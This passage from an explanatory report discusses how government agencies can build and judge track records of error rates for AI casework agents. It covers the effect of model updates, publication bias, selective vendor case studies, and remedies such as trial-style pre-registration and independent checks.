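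Agencies need good reasons to think that their agents' error rates are similar before they combine their runs. They should use the same model version, tools and permissions, and their cases should have a similar mix of documents and claimants. Agents that use the same model can still make different errors. If one agent searches by claimant number and the other by name, only the second can confuse two people called Maria Lopez.

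When the agencies differ in a known way, they can pool part of the evidence. For example, all five might combine their results on typed tenancy agreements while each keeps its own figures for handwritten notes.

### What a model update does to the record

Suppose the supplier now replaces the model at all five agencies. The 3,000 clean runs now describe a model that nobody is using. If the benefits office tests the new model on 300 fresh cases without an error, it can rule out only error rates above 1%, ten times the pooled limit. At 600 checked cases a month, the office would need five months to collect 3,000 runs. If the supplier updates the model every four months (also an invented figure), the office will never reach 3,000 runs on one model.

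Suppliers and agencies have good reasons to update their systems. GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it could move to new models as they became available, and its measured accuracy improved over successive tests. But each result applies only to the version GDS tested, so a frequently updated service never has a long track record for its current version.

The office can still use much of the old evidence if it has kept the cases. Staff have already worked out the right answer to each, which was the expensive part, so running the new model on all 600 in a test system takes little more than computer time. If the other four agencies do the same, they could rebuild the pool within days. They would need a legal basis for keeping claimants' documents that long, and they would have to add some recent cases.

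Until those results are available, an update should send the agent back from step 3 or 4 to step 2. The six agencies recommend being able to return a system to an earlier version that is known to behave well. If the contract provides for this, the office could keep using the old model at step 3 while caseworkers approve the new one's proposals. A change to the agent's tools or permissions needs the same treatment. The parts of the record that don't depend on the model remain valid after an update, such as evidence that the database rejects a change when the dates of birth don't match.

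### Why published records look too good

Agencies are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 30 agencies each check 600 cases from an agent that gets 0.3% wrong (invented figures). On average they will find about two errors each, but about five of the 30 will find none, by luck. If only those five publish, anyone who pools their results will see 3,000 cases without an error and conclude that the error rate is below 0.1%. The true rate is three times that, even though all five agencies reported their results honestly.

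Early users also tend to choose easy work, which is sensible but makes their results misleading for other offices. In another invented example, an agent gets 0.1% of typed documents wrong and 2% of handwritten ones. The first offices give it only typed documents and report an error rate of 0.1%. An office where a quarter of the documents are handwritten would get nearly 0.6% wrong, or about 115 addresses a month instead of the 20 it expected. The people in a pilot can also be unusual. In Colorado, the adjudicators took part partly because they were interested or because a manager picked them.

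Suppliers write many of the case studies. Salesforce's *87% of U.S. respondents say they would use an AI agent* reports that California's motor vehicle department cut the time to apply for a REAL ID, a federally compliant driving licence, from 35 minutes to 7, using "AI and other digital transformation efforts". A shorter form might account for most of that reduction. The figures also don't show how many applications contained mistakes. Anthropic's announcement of an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK describes what the partners hope to achieve, so an agency shouldn't count it as a result.

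Some developers are more candid. Nava's staff wrote the Los Angeles study with researchers from Georgetown University and Cornell Tech, and they report the declining use and the inconclusive results on workload. But their summary gives the 40% improvement in accuracy without mentioning that wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate, which the researchers' paper on the experiment describes at length. In-house evaluations can be just as selective in what they measure. GSA's *Learning about employees’ experience and support needs while using AI* looked at how staff in its Gemini pilot felt about the tools. It found that frequent users knew about the risk of inaccurate output and wanted more training. These findings are useful for planning courses but don't show how often the output was wrong.

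### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to keep failures from going unreported is to announce each pilot before it starts, with its task, its measure of success and the date when the results are due. Medical researchers register trials for the same reason. The US already has most of what this requires, because its inventory lists pilots. If each entry had a permanent identifier and a field for results, anyone could see which pilots had no results by their due date. The drawback is mostly political. A manager who can't hide a failure may decide not to run the pilot, so agencies would have to treat a well-measured failure as a respectable outcome.

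Comparison groups take more staff time. Magesh and colleagues write that their trial came "at a real cost" to Colorado's labour department, which had a backlog and could spare only a few adjudicators and quality-assurance staff. The benefits office could run a simpler comparison by sending a random tenth of its requests to caseworkers without the agent's help for three months. At six minutes a case, this would take caseworkers 200 hours a month (an invented figure), though at the first two steps they already read those documents.

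Reporting results separately for each kind of case shows whether an agent has been tested only on easy work, but it requires more checking. One test of 1,260 cases takes 126 hours, so separate tests of that size for typed documents, handwritten notes and shelter letters take 378 hours. Having outsiders do the checking removes the temptation to be lenient. Two benefits offices could check each other's samples if the law lets them see each other's claimants' records. A university team would be more independent but would probably charge for the work.

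The office can write into its contract with a supplier the right to publish error counts, incidents and model versions, even if the supplier objects. It may have to pay more for that clause. It can also refuse to appear in a supplier's case study that leaves out the number of cases and errors.

The agency that does the measuring bears all these costs, while others get most of the benefits. An office with a tight budget will reasonably measure only what it needs for its own decision. A central body could pay for the rest. GSA, for instance, could discount the USAi fee for agencies that publish all eight parts of a track record, whether the results are good or bad. The discount would have to be the same either way, or agencies would have one more reason to report success.

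An agency that receives someone else's track record can check whether it applies locally with about 60 hours of staff time. Suppose the second benefits office reads that the agent gets 0.19% of addresses wrong, and then checks 600 random drafts of its own on step 1 (invented figures). If the published rate applies there, the office should find about one error, and would find four or more only about 3% of the time. Four or more errors would therefore be a strong sign that its claimants, documents or version of the agent are different. The office should then set the other office's figures aside and build its own record, starting with whatever those errors have in common.
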